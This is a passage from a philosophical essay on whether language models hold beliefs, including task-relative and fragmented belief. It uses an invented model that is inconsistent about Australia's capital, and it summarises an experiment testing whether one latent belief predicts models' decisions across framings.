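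Perhaps people supply the intention instead. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that it comes from the people who rated answers during fine-tuning, since a model without that training could probably do the task too. They also doubt that it comes from the user, because the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had produced the request. They find it more promising that readers give the name its meaning, but this view seems to count too many things as meaningful. Suppose frogs evolved to make a noise like "rain" on nights before wet weather. English speakers could use the noise as a forecast, but it still wouldn't be an English word.

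Meaning could also come from the developers. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the intentions behind a model's design can give its outputs meaning and make them true or false. Lederman and Mahowald object that one team could build a model to measure the probability of sentences, while another built the same model as a chatbot. They find it odd to say that only the chatbot's text would have meaning. But this may not be so odd, since a line of stones can be a signal if a hiker laid it but not if a river did. Anyone who sides with Hattiangadi and Schoubye will instead say that the name, like the rest of a model's output, means nothing.

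The example gives only some evidence that models have intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald claim no more. They also have some sympathy for a version of bibliotechnism on which the new names don't refer to anything. Continuing the conversation could give better evidence. If the model intended the name for Robespierre, its answers should include that Marion Starlight was born in Arras and trained as a lawyer. If it was only making up a plausible revolutionary, its answers should soon stop matching Robespierre's life.

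### Continuing the text

Bibliotechnism is a view about what models are, not directly about how to predict them. We could predict them from the design stance, by asking how texts like the model's input usually continue. Shanahan gives several examples where this works well. In one, developers could get BOT to answer questions by putting a hidden script before each one, in which a user questions a knowledgeable assistant. This helps because dialogue in plays and film scripts usually looks like that. In another, he gives a model the patterns "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", followed by "crick, crack ->". The most likely continuation is "cruck", which we can predict without attributing any belief about the world to the model.

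The same method can take account of fine-tuning. Shanahan imagines a divisive politician called Boris Frump. Before fine-tuning, a model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an insult. If the people rating its answers prefer neutral ones, then after fine-tuning it will continue with something like "well-known politician". We can predict this from what the raters want, without considering what the model thinks of him.

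*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the design stance isn't sufficient for language models, because knowing about graphics cards and network layers hardly helps anyone get a useful reply and because the output is in practice indistinguishable from a person's. This is a good reason to ignore the hardware, but it doesn't count against predictions based on the training text, which are about as easy to make as predictions based on beliefs.

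These predictions also do well on the invented model from the first section. If it continues text in the usual way, we can expect Canberra in quizzes and Sydney in holiday writing without assuming that it wants to please visitors.

However, this method often depends on the intentional stance. To work out how a text about Professor Lu would continue, we ask what a well-informed person would write about a French historian, so we are predicting what an imaginary writer would do from her beliefs. The method competes with attributing beliefs to the model only when the two give different predictions, which should happen mostly when a model contradicts itself or makes mistakes that a well-informed writer wouldn't. If such cases are rare, avoiding talk of the model's beliefs gains little, and if they are common, the premise about prediction is doubtful.

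### Inner states, goals and narrow beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein offer other reasons to think that language models have beliefs. They say that nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, so they look for both. They take five conditions on representation from different theories. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, affect its behaviour, support familiar kinds of reasoning, be structured like the things they represent, and come from a selection process. They argue that language models meet all five, with training as the selection process.

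One of their examples is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to label each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, so the model carried information about the board even though it had only learned to predict sequences of moves. This is evidence against Shanahan's claim that such mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth, but only limited evidence, because the moves in Othello completely determine the board, whereas sentences about Australia don't determine the facts about Australia.

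Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident about action. They ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting its goals. They find the evidence from games suggestive but inconclusive. A system could represent every square on the board without wanting to win. They also mention that models may be so unlike existing minds that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts apply to them.

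Goals are easier to find in language agents, programs that add a memory and a planning procedure to a language model. *AI Wellbeing* describes one from an experiment by Park and colleagues (2023), whose initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. These agents also consult their goals when deciding whether to pay attention to something new. Both interpretationists and dispositionalists could say that this agent wants to hold a party. But the desire would belong to the whole program, and a language model on its own might not want anything.

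Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) argue more directly. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, they start from the fact that language models answer questions and make suggestions, rather than from a theory of belief, and conclude that models have beliefs and desires. This fits how most people talk about chatbots. But sceptics can reply that BOT answers Alice only in the loose sense in which a timetable answers a traveller's question. To rule this out, Cappelen and Dever need a reason to take "answer" literally that doesn't already assume the model has beliefs.

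Models might also have beliefs of a limited kind. List thinks agency can be richer or narrower, and David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" for a state we can attribute by interpreting behaviour, without deciding whether it is a full belief. A model whose behaviour was mostly consistent could have many quasi-beliefs, but none on subjects where its behaviour was inconsistent.

Beliefs could also be narrow in being only about what to write. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that if a person produced similar text, we would assume she wanted to give cooperative replies and believed her words did so. He asks whether the same holds for language models. One possible answer is that a model wants only to reply well, just as a chess computer wants only to win, and that its beliefs are all about which replies are good. When the model wrote "Canberra", it would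 then believe only that "Canberra" was a good reply, and would have no belief about Australia. As with Dennett's lectern, such beliefs explain something only if we can work out in advance which replies the model will think are good.

### Contact with the world

Suppose a model has an internal state that is associated with the word "Canberra" and affects what it writes. It isn't obvious what makes this state about a city in Australia. Dennett's thermostat needed more connections to the world before its states were clearly about heat, and a model that has only processed text seems to lack such connections. We may be able to predict its output equally well by saying that it believes Canberra is the capital or by saying that it tracks how the words "Canberra" and "capital" occur together. If so, successful prediction gives no reason to prefer the claim about the city.

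Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) connect this problem to communication. As Lederman and Mahowald summarize their argument, meaning is a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and models cannot learn those intentions because they have no perceptual contact with the things speakers talk about. Shanahan adds that when Bob answers Alice, he knows that she asked, has some idea of what she wants to know and expects his answer to affect what she believes, but that BOT understands none of this.

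One reply is that people can talk about things they have never encountered. Most people who refer to Shakespeare can do so because they learned his name through a chain of speakers going back to people who knew him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) therefore argue that whether a model can refer to Shakespeare depends on whether it belongs to our speech community. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) instead suggest that words get their meanings from the relations among concepts, which a model could learn from text. Either reply could explain why a model's internal state is about Canberra.

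Shanahan objected that nothing counts as a belief about the world unless the system can revise its beliefs in light of evidence from that world. Bob can consult a map, ask someone who knows or go and look, but a model on its own can't do any of these. This is the most serious objection in his paper, because it would apply even if the model's answers were always right. But it depends on what the system can do. Shanahan accepted that the intentional stance would be "more compelling" for a system that regularly checked its facts against a source like Wikipedia. He still advised caution, because such a system hadn't learned language by living among other people. Many chatbots now search the web and accept images, so his objection about evidence is weaker for them than for BOT.

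Sceptics continued to press these objections in 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers Grindrod's argument that models' words have meaning because models produce them using a mapping between their internal states and the world. It replies that the mapping could exist without the model using it intentionally, and finds no strong evidence that models have the intentionality people attribute to them. *AI and World Models* (2026) goes further, saying that there are no beliefs inside language models and that people attribute them out of an instinct to see minds in anything that converses.

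If we have such an instinct, we should be careful about our first impressions of chatbots. But interpretationists can accept this, because they judge attributions of belief by how well they predict behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald discuss ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot. Someone who talked to it for an hour might be convinced that it had beliefs, but would be wrong, because we can predict its behaviour better by treating it as a table of stock replies. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) separates belief from consciousness, and argues for more caution in attributing consciousness than in attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires.

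### What these views predict about the trip to Sydney

Goldstein and Lederman's formula requires a set of beliefs and desires that predicts the actions of a single system. If that system is the model, the set must predict both the quiz answers and the trip. A belief that the capital is Canberra and a desire to please visitors would predict both. We should then expect the model to choose Canberra if the user mentions an appointment at parliament. But Goldstein and Lederman treat each conversation as a separate agent, so the agent that planned the trip might believe that the capital is Sydney. If it does, it should answer "Sydney" when the user asks for the capital in the same conversation.

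The appointment wouldn't distinguish between the intentional stance and the design stance, since most writing about Australia's parliament mentions Canberra too. A task that resembles neither a quiz nor a travel guide would work better. For example, the user could, without naming either city, ask for a computer program that draws a line on a map from Peru's capital to Australia's. A model that believes Australia's capital is Canberra should end the line there. To make a prediction from the design stance, we would first have to decide which kinds of existing text the request most resembles.

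Even if the program draws the line to Canberra, Shanahan need not agree that a simple system like BOT believes anything. He would want to know whether it could check the location and correct a mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein would look for an internal state that represents Canberra as the capital, and ask whether the trip to Sydney served some stable goal. On the view that a model's beliefs are only about good replies, the four original answers don't contradict each other, because "Canberra" can be a good reply to a quiz and Sydney a good choice for a holiday. Someone who attributes quasi-beliefs only where behaviour is consistent could say that the model has them about the capitals of France and Peru, but not about the capital of Australia.

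## What it means for a belief to be relative to a task

Someone who finds the invented model too inconsistent to have a belief about Australia's capital could instead say that it has two beliefs, one for answering quiz questions (that the capital is Canberra) and one for planning holidays (that it is Sydney). This could mean several things, and on some readings the model has a single ordinary belief.

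### Adding the task

"Ann believes that the shop is shut" has the form "S believes p", which connects a person with a proposition. A task-relative attribution has the form "S believes p for task t". If belief is relative in this way, "S believes p" is incomplete, and is neither true nor false until someone specifies the task. "The post office is on the left" is incomplete in a similar way. It is true for someone walking up the street and false for someone walking down it, and it makes no sense to ask which side the post office is really on.

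An interpretationist can state the difference exactly. Take a system S, a range of tasks, and a fixed set of desires. S has outright beliefs if

there is one set of beliefs B such that, for every task t, B predicts well enough what S does on t.

Task-relative belief requires only that

for every task t, there is some set of beliefs B(t) that predicts well enough what S does on t.

S then believes p for t if p is in B(t). The second condition is easier to meet, because a single set that works for every task also satisfies it. Belief varies with the task only when the second condition holds and the first fails.

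The desires have to stay fixed because otherwise we could explain any difference between tasks by changing what the system wants instead of what it believes. But they can be any desires that fit all the behaviour. If the invented model wants to please visitors, it may have an outright belief that the capital is Canberra, even if the trip looks odd.

### Evidence, access, belief and standards

Sometimes only our evidence for a belief varies with the task. A patient who can't speak after an operation can't tell a nurse what day he thinks it is, but he can point to it on a calendar. His belief is the same in both tasks. Likewise, a holiday plan may be poor evidence of what a model believes about capitals, because so much else affects where people go on holiday. If this view is right, better tests should converge on one answer.

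In other cases a person has a piece of information but can use it only for some purposes. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. Jack readily answers that she lives in 23-H when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, but he can't say who lives in 23-H. He could redirect a letter addressed to her, but couldn't greet her by name through her door. Elga and Rayo compare this to a phone book sorted by name, which contains the same listings as one sorted by number but is nearly useless for finding out whose number you have. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network's weights would hold the beliefs it keeps when it isn't using them, and its activations would hold the ones in use. A model with Jack's trouble would have the fact in its weights,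 but some requests would fail to activate it.

When Jack can't recall his neighbour's name, he doesn't confidently use a wrong one. The invented model, however, books Sydney without hesitation, so anyone who thinks it merely fails to access its belief about Canberra must also explain why it chooses Sydney. Perhaps it falls back on Australia's most famous city.

The belief itself may also vary with the task. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness to a crime who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups. When she works with a police artist, she just as confidently produces a sketch of a man with a fat face and no beard. She has one picture of him for recognizing and another for describing, and nothing in her behaviour suggests that she has a single stored belief about his appearance that she is failing to reach.

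Finally, the standard for calling something a belief may vary with the attributor's purposes. A quizmaster and a travel agent could read the same record of the invented model's four hundred conversations. The quizmaster says the model believes Australia's capital is Canberra because it never gets the question wrong, while the travel agent says it doesn't because she wouldn't trust it with a booking. They may agree about everything the model has done and will do, and differ only in how much they require before saying "believes". They could have the same disagreement about a system that did only one task.

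Only the witness has task-relative beliefs in the sense defined above. How sharply her case differs from Jack's depends on one's theory of belief. A representationalist will ask whether there is one stored state or two, and some researchers have looked for separately stored facts inside language models. Elga and Rayo deliberately leave this open. They borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh, in which some book buyers care only about quick delivery, not whether the seller had the book in a warehouse or printed it on demand. For an interpretationist, the difference is that Jack lacks an answer for one purpose, whereas the witness has contrary answers for two.

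### Task, domain and context

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) uses "task" to mean the format in which someone queries a fact, such as an open question, a blank to fill in, multiple choice, choosing the incorrect option, or judging whether a statement is true. A system is task-invariant if it gives the same answer about a fact, from the same source, in every format. Planning a trip is a task in a broader sense, because the model has to use a fact, such as what the capital is, to do it. It isn't a query format, because the user never asks for that fact.

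Task-relativity concerns a single proposition in a single domain, where a domain is a subject matter such as geography or medicine. The four requests to the invented model, for example, all depend on the same fact of geography. A model might be reliable about capitals and unreliable about drug doses, but this doesn't make its beliefs relative to anything. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "the maximum dose is four grams" are different propositions, and a system can believe one outright without believing the other.

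A context is a stretch of text. Different contexts can set the same task, since a user can ask for Australia's capital in many wordings or after any amount of small talk. One context can also contain several tasks. If a user asks for a travel plan with a box of facts about the country at the top, the model might write "Capital: Canberra" in the box and then book a hotel in Sydney.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, gives a human example of this, adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Ron plays excellent chess but is terrible at explaining it. While winning his own game in the common room, he gives his classmates sincere but dreadful advice about theirs. We need to attribute sound beliefs about strategy to explain his moves and bad ones to explain his advice, even though he is playing and advising in the same place at the same time. We therefore have to specify which part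 of his behaviour each set of beliefs guides, as well as the situations in which he uses it.

### Fragmented minds

The idea that one mind can work from several bodies of information is older than language models. Lewis (1982) uses himself as an example in *Logic for Equivocators*. He once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs can't all be true. He explains that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments and that he drew on different fragments in different situations. The belief about the street belonged to one fragment, the belief about the railway to another, and the belief that they were parallel to both. When he noticed the conflict, he concluded that both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

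Egan describes how such a person might behave. If someone asks Lewis on Nassau Street which way is north, he points across the street. On the train, he points along the track. To get from the street to the track or back, he walks at right angles to them. Egan argues that it doesn't help to describe him with a single, inconsistent set of beliefs, because it is hard to say what someone would do if he believed in a geometrically impossible town. Lewis always behaved like someone with a sensible map, though not always the same one, rather than choosing directions at random. Egan borrows an image from Seth Yalcin, in which a person's beliefs are less like a single map than like an atlas whose pages are each consistent on their own.

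Fragmentation also explains why people miss things that follow from what they believe, a well-known use that *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* credits to Stalnaker. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a thunderstorm cut off the power. The friend thought, "I can't watch the movie anymore", and went upstairs to check email on the computer, despite knowing that computers need electricity. The friend had updated the beliefs about the television but not those about the computer. Egan argues that new evidence must often update only some fragments, because if everything a person learned updated all of them, the fragments would gradually become alike.

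Lewis thinks a person with fragmented beliefs can still believe things outright. By his rule, something is true according to a person's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. So he believed each of the three things about Princeton, but not all three together, since no fragment contained them all. By the same rule, the invented model believes that the capital is Canberra and believes that the capital is Sydney, but doesn't believe that it is both. Lewis mentions a stricter rule that counts only what every fragment contains, on which the model believes neither. Both rules give "the model believes p" a truth value without naming a task, so one can accept that a mind has fragments without accepting the stronger view that outright attributions are incomplete.

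Fragments also don't have to correspond to tasks. Egan suggests that they might be separated by questions, tasks, circumstances, physical locations or incoming stimuli, among other things. Lewis changed maps when he changed places, even if his task in both places was to point north. Belief is task-relative when it is fragmented and the task determines which fragment is active.

### An access table for the trip to Sydney

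Elga and Rayo write down such states of mind in what they call an access table. Each row pairs a choice the agent might face with the information available to the agent for making it. If the agent acts rationally on that information and we know what it wants, the table predicts what it will do. For the invented model, it might look like this:

| Task | Information available for the task |
|---|---|
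| Answer an open question about the capital | The capital is Canberra |
| Pick the capital from a list | The capital is Canberra |
| Judge the statement that Sydney is the capital | The capital is not Sydney |
| Plan a trip to the capital | The capital is Sydney |

The entry for judging the statement is weaker than the two above it, because someone who thought the capital was Melbourne would also mark the statement as false. If the user also asked about "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and the model marked it as true, we could merge the first three rows into a single row for answering questions.

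Saying that the model believes both things, or that it is confused, leaves out which belief guides which task. Elga and Rayo show this by adding a second witness, who picks out men without beards but produces sketches of men with them. Both witnesses are confused about the beard and believe contrary things about it, but a detective would need to know which was which. Similarly, "it believes both" would be equally true of a model that said Sydney in quizzes and booked hotels in Canberra. The table distinguishes the two models, and only the one that books hotels in Canberra is safe to use as a travel agent.

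The rows can also contain degrees of belief. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) gives each choice its own assignment of probabilities, and a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected value by that assignment. Suppose the model's degree of belief that the capital is Canberra is 0.98 for quizzes but 0.05 for trips, where it gives Sydney 0.95. Suppose also that it wants only to put the visitor in the capital. The model books a hotel in Sydney, because that has a 95 per cent chance of meeting its aim by the probabilities for trips. It would have chosen Canberra if it had used the probabilities for quizzes. The desire is the same in both calculations, as the definition requires.

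Elga and Rayo argue that we can't drop the extra column and describe an agent just by what it believes, because every workable account has to mention the conditions for recall somewhere. The obvious alternative is that someone who believes a claim can fill in any blank in it. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France should be able to complete both "Paris is the capital of ___" and "___ is the capital of France". Jack is a counterexample whether or not we say he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, because he can fill in her apartment number but not her name. Saying that he only forms the belief when he hears her name doesn't avoid the problem, since something about Jack must explain why her name brings the number to mind so easily. If we call it a memory, we still have to say which questions enable him to recall it. The argument shows that a full description of Jack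 must include these conditions, but it doesn't show that they are part of what the word "believes" means.

They find Lewis's rule for outright belief tempting but don't adopt it, because they think the connection between a table and ordinary talk of belief is too messy for any simple principle. As a rough guide, they suggest attributing a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people regard as typical of that belief. By that standard, the invented model might believe outright that the capital is Canberra, if trips are a rare exception.

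### How many rows?

A table with enough rows can fit any behaviour. If each of the invented model's four hundred conversations counted as a separate task, a table with four hundred rows would match its behaviour perfectly but predict nothing about the next conversation. Egan regards this as an urgent problem. He thinks there must be something an agent could do that would make it wrong to explain its behaviour by beliefs, but a table with unlimited rows would fit whatever the agent did. The lectern example has the same problem, since each attribution would come after the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

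Elga and Rayo answer that the rows should be fine enough to account for as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe that behaviour systematically. For the invented model, a row for answering questions and a row for arranging travel would meet both requirements well. We can also test them. The model should book trains to Sydney when the user asks for trains to the capital, and should choose Canberra when the user asks it to match countries with their capitals. If it booked flights to Sydney but trains to Canberra, we would have to add a row, and after enough such additions the table would no longer be useful.

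Other philosophers would tie the rows to something inside the head. Egan reports that Bendana and Mandelbaum require fragments to match how a mind actually stores its information. This stops anyone from adding rows at will, but it makes the account depend on what psychologists find. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* presents the choice as a dilemma in which fragments risk either explaining very little or conflicting with the evidence.

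### What task-relative belief is not

When someone changes her mind, she also acts on different beliefs at different times. A woman who thinks a meeting is on Tuesday, then reads a notice that moves it to Wednesday, will say Wednesday, write Wednesday in her diary and turn up on Wednesday. The new belief replaces the old one for every purpose, and if we repeat a question she answered earlier, she gives a new answer. The invented model can't have changed its mind between conversations, because each one started afresh. Whatever order the conversations come in, it answers Canberra for the quiz questions and Sydney for the trip. But a person can change her mind for some purposes only. If the woman says Wednesday when a colleague asks but goes to the meeting room on Tuesday out of habit, her beliefs now differ by task.

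Task-relative belief is most likely to be confused with acceptance. In *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), Michael Bratman argues that what a person accepts, or takes for granted in her planning, can reasonably vary with her practical situation (his "context"), while what she believes does not. Suppose a builder expects the timber for a job to cost between £4,000 and £5,000. She puts £5,000 in her quote because a quote that is too low would ruin her. She accepts the higher figure for quoting, but if a friend asks what she expects to pay, even while she is writing the quote, she says about £4,500. A single belief about the price, together with her fear of a loss, explains both the quote and her answer.

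If the invented model had only accepted that the capital was Sydney, we should be able to find a similar reason, and we should expect the model to answer "Canberra" if the user interrupted the planning to ask. It is hard to think of such a reason, since getting the capital wrong doesn't help anyone who wants to visit it. A user could produce something closer to acceptance by telling the model to assume that Australia has moved its capital to Sydney. Chalmers lists supposition as a separate attitude from belief. Someone can suppose that it is raining to work out whether a match would go ahead, while believing that it is dry.

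Pretending also leaves a person's beliefs as they were. In *Truth in Fiction*, Lewis treats storytelling as a kind of pretence in which the storyteller purports to tell the truth about things he knows. A father who plays shops with his daughter pays for his groceries with leaves, but he doesn't try to pay with leaves at the supermarket, and he would stop the game at once if she tried to eat one of the stones that stand for potatoes. His beliefs about leaves and stones guide him even while he plays. The witness working on her sketch has no second belief that differs from what she draws. It is harder to say whether a language model playing a character has one, but the invented user who asked for a trip did not invite the model to play a character.

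Schwitzgebel's in-between cases are much closer, and he and the defenders of fragmentation often discuss the same people. Elga and Rayo take from him the example of Juliet, who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that the races are equally intelligent. Yet most of her spontaneous reactions are racist, and when she helps to hire an office manager, the black applicants don't seem to her the brightest even if they are. Schwitzgebel says that she is in between believing and not believing in equality. On the task-relative view, she fully believes it for argument and doesn't believe it for judging people. These answers needn't conflict, because Schwitzgebel's describes her overall profile and the task-relative one describes its parts. Egan wonders how different they are, since a full description of an in-between case also has to include what the person does in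 each situation.

Naming the task does not explain behaviour that varies within it. If a model answered the same question with Canberra in fifty-five conversations out of a hundred and Sydney in the rest, we could say that it was in between, or that its degree of belief was near a half, but not that its belief depended on the task. The invented model is different because each task gives the same result every time.

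A system may also fail at a task because it lacks a skill. A child who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia may fail a multiple-choice test because she doesn't understand that she should tick only one box. She will then do badly on every question, not just the one about Australia. Elhelo and colleagues use this pattern to separate missing skills from missing information. They treat a failure as evidence against a shared store of facts only if the model gives the fact in another format and is competent in the format where it fails. They count it as competent in a format when it reliably gives at least a quarter of the tested facts in that format. We could test the invented model by asking for trips to the capitals of France and Peru. If it books Paris and Lima, it can plan a trip to a capital, and the problem concerns Australia.

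Skill and information are sometimes hard to separate. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with brain damage who can't say which way a slot is tilted, or hold a card at the matching angle, but who turns the card correctly as soon as she tries to post it through the slot. Cyclists typically begin a right turn by steering left, but most will say they steer right if asked. Elga and Rayo treat both cases as information available for one kind of action and not for another, and suggest that this may be what separates knowing how to do something from knowing that something is so. But if every skill consists of information available for a task, every competent system has task-relative information, and the idea no longer identifies anything unusual about the witness or the invented model.

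### Knowledge that consists of abilities

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, make tasks central to their account of what language models know. They grant models "instrumental knowledge", meaning knowledge of true propositions that comes from a system's abilities, including the ability to do many kinds of task. They contrast it with "worldly knowledge", which requires a system to grasp a proposition by using a model of the things the proposition is about. A person knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball because she can imagine how the objects would move. A language model might get the same answer from patterns in which phrases occur together in its training text.

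According to Yildirim and Paul, a model acquires instrumental knowledge because predicting text often requires it to infer what task the text sets. After a long article, "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) signals that a summary is coming, and a paragraph in English beside one in French suggests translation. The model adjusts its predictions to fit the task it infers. Yildirim and Paul think a system could translate well in this way with little or no worldly knowledge.

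They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it was easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly every time. When they asked the same question about a sphere and a cube, it wrongly chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. They suggest that comparing phrases works less well when the phrases are rarer. Task-relative belief doesn't explain this inconsistency, because the two prompts ask for the same physical comparison and differ only in wording. To fit GPT-4's answers into an access table, we would need a row for each choice of words, and dividing tasks that finely makes a table trivial.

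Yildirim and Paul's definition of instrumental knowledge doesn't make it relative to a task either. A system has instrumental knowledge of a proposition if it can infer the proposition in response to a prompt and has a wide enough range of other abilities. The invented model infers that Canberra is the capital whenever someone asks. If its other abilities are good enough, it has instrumental knowledge of this outright, despite the trip to Sydney. The definition is closer to Lewis's rule, on which one fragment is enough, than to the view that we must name a task before we can say what a system knows. Yildirim and Paul follow the traditional view that ordinary knowledge includes belief, but they define instrumental knowledge by abilities alone, so inferring that models have beliefs requires a further premise. Interpretationism could supply one if the abilities were regular enough to predict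 by attributing beliefs.

Yildirim and Paul also use tasks to explain how much a model learns about the world. A detailed model of how liquids flow takes a lot of computation, and a rough one is enough to predict whether a spill will run left or right, though not its exact path. They suggest that training makes a similar trade-off, so that language models represent the world only in as much detail as their common tasks require. The same rough information could then be enough for one task but not for another. A traveller who knows only that Canberra is somewhere inland from Sydney can choose the right flight but couldn't drive there without a map. Her belief is the same in both cases. For belief itself to vary, the information would have to change with the task. Yildirim and Paul come closest to this idea when they ask, without answering, whether "task-conditioned world models" could make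 instrumental knowledge precise.

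## Testing whether one belief predicts a model's behaviour across tasks

Under the interpretationist definition in the previous section, a system has outright beliefs if one set of beliefs predicts what it does on every task. Nobody could test this for everything a language model might believe. Testing it for a single yes-or-no question is easier, because the set of beliefs reduces to one degree of belief between 0 and 1. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder gave nine models sixteen tasks using the same information, then checked whether a degree of belief inferred from some of the responses predicted the others.

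### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model read a short profile of a patient from an American health survey. The unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to find them. The unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials for two conditions of a social science experiment and had to judge whether people in condition A gave higher answers on average than people in condition B.

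Three of the sixteen prompts asked how likely this was. One asked for a number, one for a choice on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a choice among five ranges of probability. The other thirteen prompts asked for a decision. For the kidney patients, one asked only whether to screen the patient. Four told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent. Four offered a bet on the disease, and four stated how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one. Every prompt told the model to give its reasoning first.

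The researchers chose the bets and costs to match the thresholds. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected gain is *pr* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). A bet that wins four points is therefore worth taking when the probability is above 20 per cent. If missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, screening is also worthwhile above 20 per cent. A model that maximises expected value should make the same decision in all three framings.

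### A belief that nobody observes directly

Smolin and Wilder do not assume that the probability a model states is what it believes. They suppose that the model has a latent belief *z* about each case, and that each of its sixteen responses reflects *z* imperfectly. The stated probability varies around *z*, which fixes the scale. For the decisions, they use the formula

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*).

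Here *a* = 1 means that the model acts, for example by screening the patient or taking the bet, and Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) is the probability that it does so. The logit of a probability *z* is the natural logarithm of its odds, *z*/(1 − *z*). Each prompt has its own α and β, which the researchers estimate from the model's responses. The slope β measures how sharply the model's choices depend on its belief. The fitted threshold for a prompt is the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to act or not, which occurs when logit(*z*) equals −α/β.

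Suppose a model's latent belief that a patient has kidney disease is 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3, and β is 3. When the prompt describes the consequences of mistakes, the fitted threshold is 0.20, or odds of 1 to 4. The odds for the belief are then 2.67 times the odds for the threshold. The formula raises this ratio to the power β, so the odds that the model screens the patient are 2.67³, or about 19 to 1, a 95 per cent chance. When the prompt offers an equivalent bet, the fitted threshold is 0.35, and the same calculation gives odds of about 1.9 to 1 that the model bets, a 65 per cent chance, even though its belief is the same. If β were only 0.5, the chance of screening in the first framing would be about 62 per cent, and we could predict the model's behaviour from its belief much less reliably.

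The slope has to be positive because a model that prefers to screen sick patients should become more likely to screen as its belief that the patient is sick rises. Without such restrictions, the test would be too easy to pass, since a single number with enough digits could encode any pattern of sixteen responses. This is the problem of the lectern again. Wilder concludes in a blog post that we have to start with some standard for how a rational agent's beliefs relate to its actions. The latent belief model also assumes that the responses are independent once *z* is fixed, so *z* has to account for all the dependence between them.

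However, the formula can't always separate a change of threshold from a change of belief. The 65 per cent chance of betting in the example follows from a belief of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.35, but also from a belief of about 0.24 and a threshold of 0.20. We could therefore say the model is less convinced of the disease when it bets. Smolin and Wilder keep the belief fixed and let the threshold vary, which is simpler. But if betting always lowered the odds of the model's belief by the same factor, its decisions would look the same. This alternative is only worth considering where the fitted thresholds differ between framings.

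### How well one belief predicts the other responses

After estimating α and β, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* for each case they had set aside, using the model's three probability judgments, and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments. Their main score, the concordance index, is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. For instance, if the model screened one patient and not another, the prediction should give the first a higher chance of being screened. The index is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

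The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 across the three domains, and the predictions accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their responses. Less capable models scored much lower, and their decisions tended to follow the latent belief, but only loosely.

The researchers also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and allowing more complicated relations between belief and action. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. A second number should have helped if, for instance, one belief had guided the model's probability judgments and a largely unrelated one had guided its bets.

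They then tested whether the formula could predict decisions in situations the observer had never seen. They estimated it from two framings and predicted decisions in the third, did the same with domains, or held out a framing and a domain at once. For example, an observer might watch a model decide which patients to screen at a given threshold, then predict how it would bet on a game of Werewolf. Since nobody can fit a threshold for an unseen prompt, they used the threshold that the instructions implied, with a single α and β for all framings. For the best models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than before.

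This second test is closer to the definition of outright belief, which holds a system's desires fixed. The first test fitted a separate threshold for each prompt, so a model could count as coherent even if it seemed to want different things in different framings.

Three of the models show how much the thresholds can vary. For GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model and the strongest of the three, the fitted thresholds were close to those in the instructions, and the framing made little difference. They were further off for Qwen3 32B and furthest for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. When the prompt described the action as a bet, the weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act. Smolin and Wilder don't insist that this is irrational, because a risk-averse person might do the same.

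Asking a strong model for a probability is usually enough to predict its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions from the stated probability alone with predictions from all the other responses, counting only the part of each score above chance. For instance, if the stated probability gave a concordance of 0.88 and the full set gave 0.90, with chance at 0.50, the share would be 0.38/0.40, or 95 per cent. The actual share was over 90 per cent for the best models and considerably lower for weak ones.

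### What a stated probability leaves out

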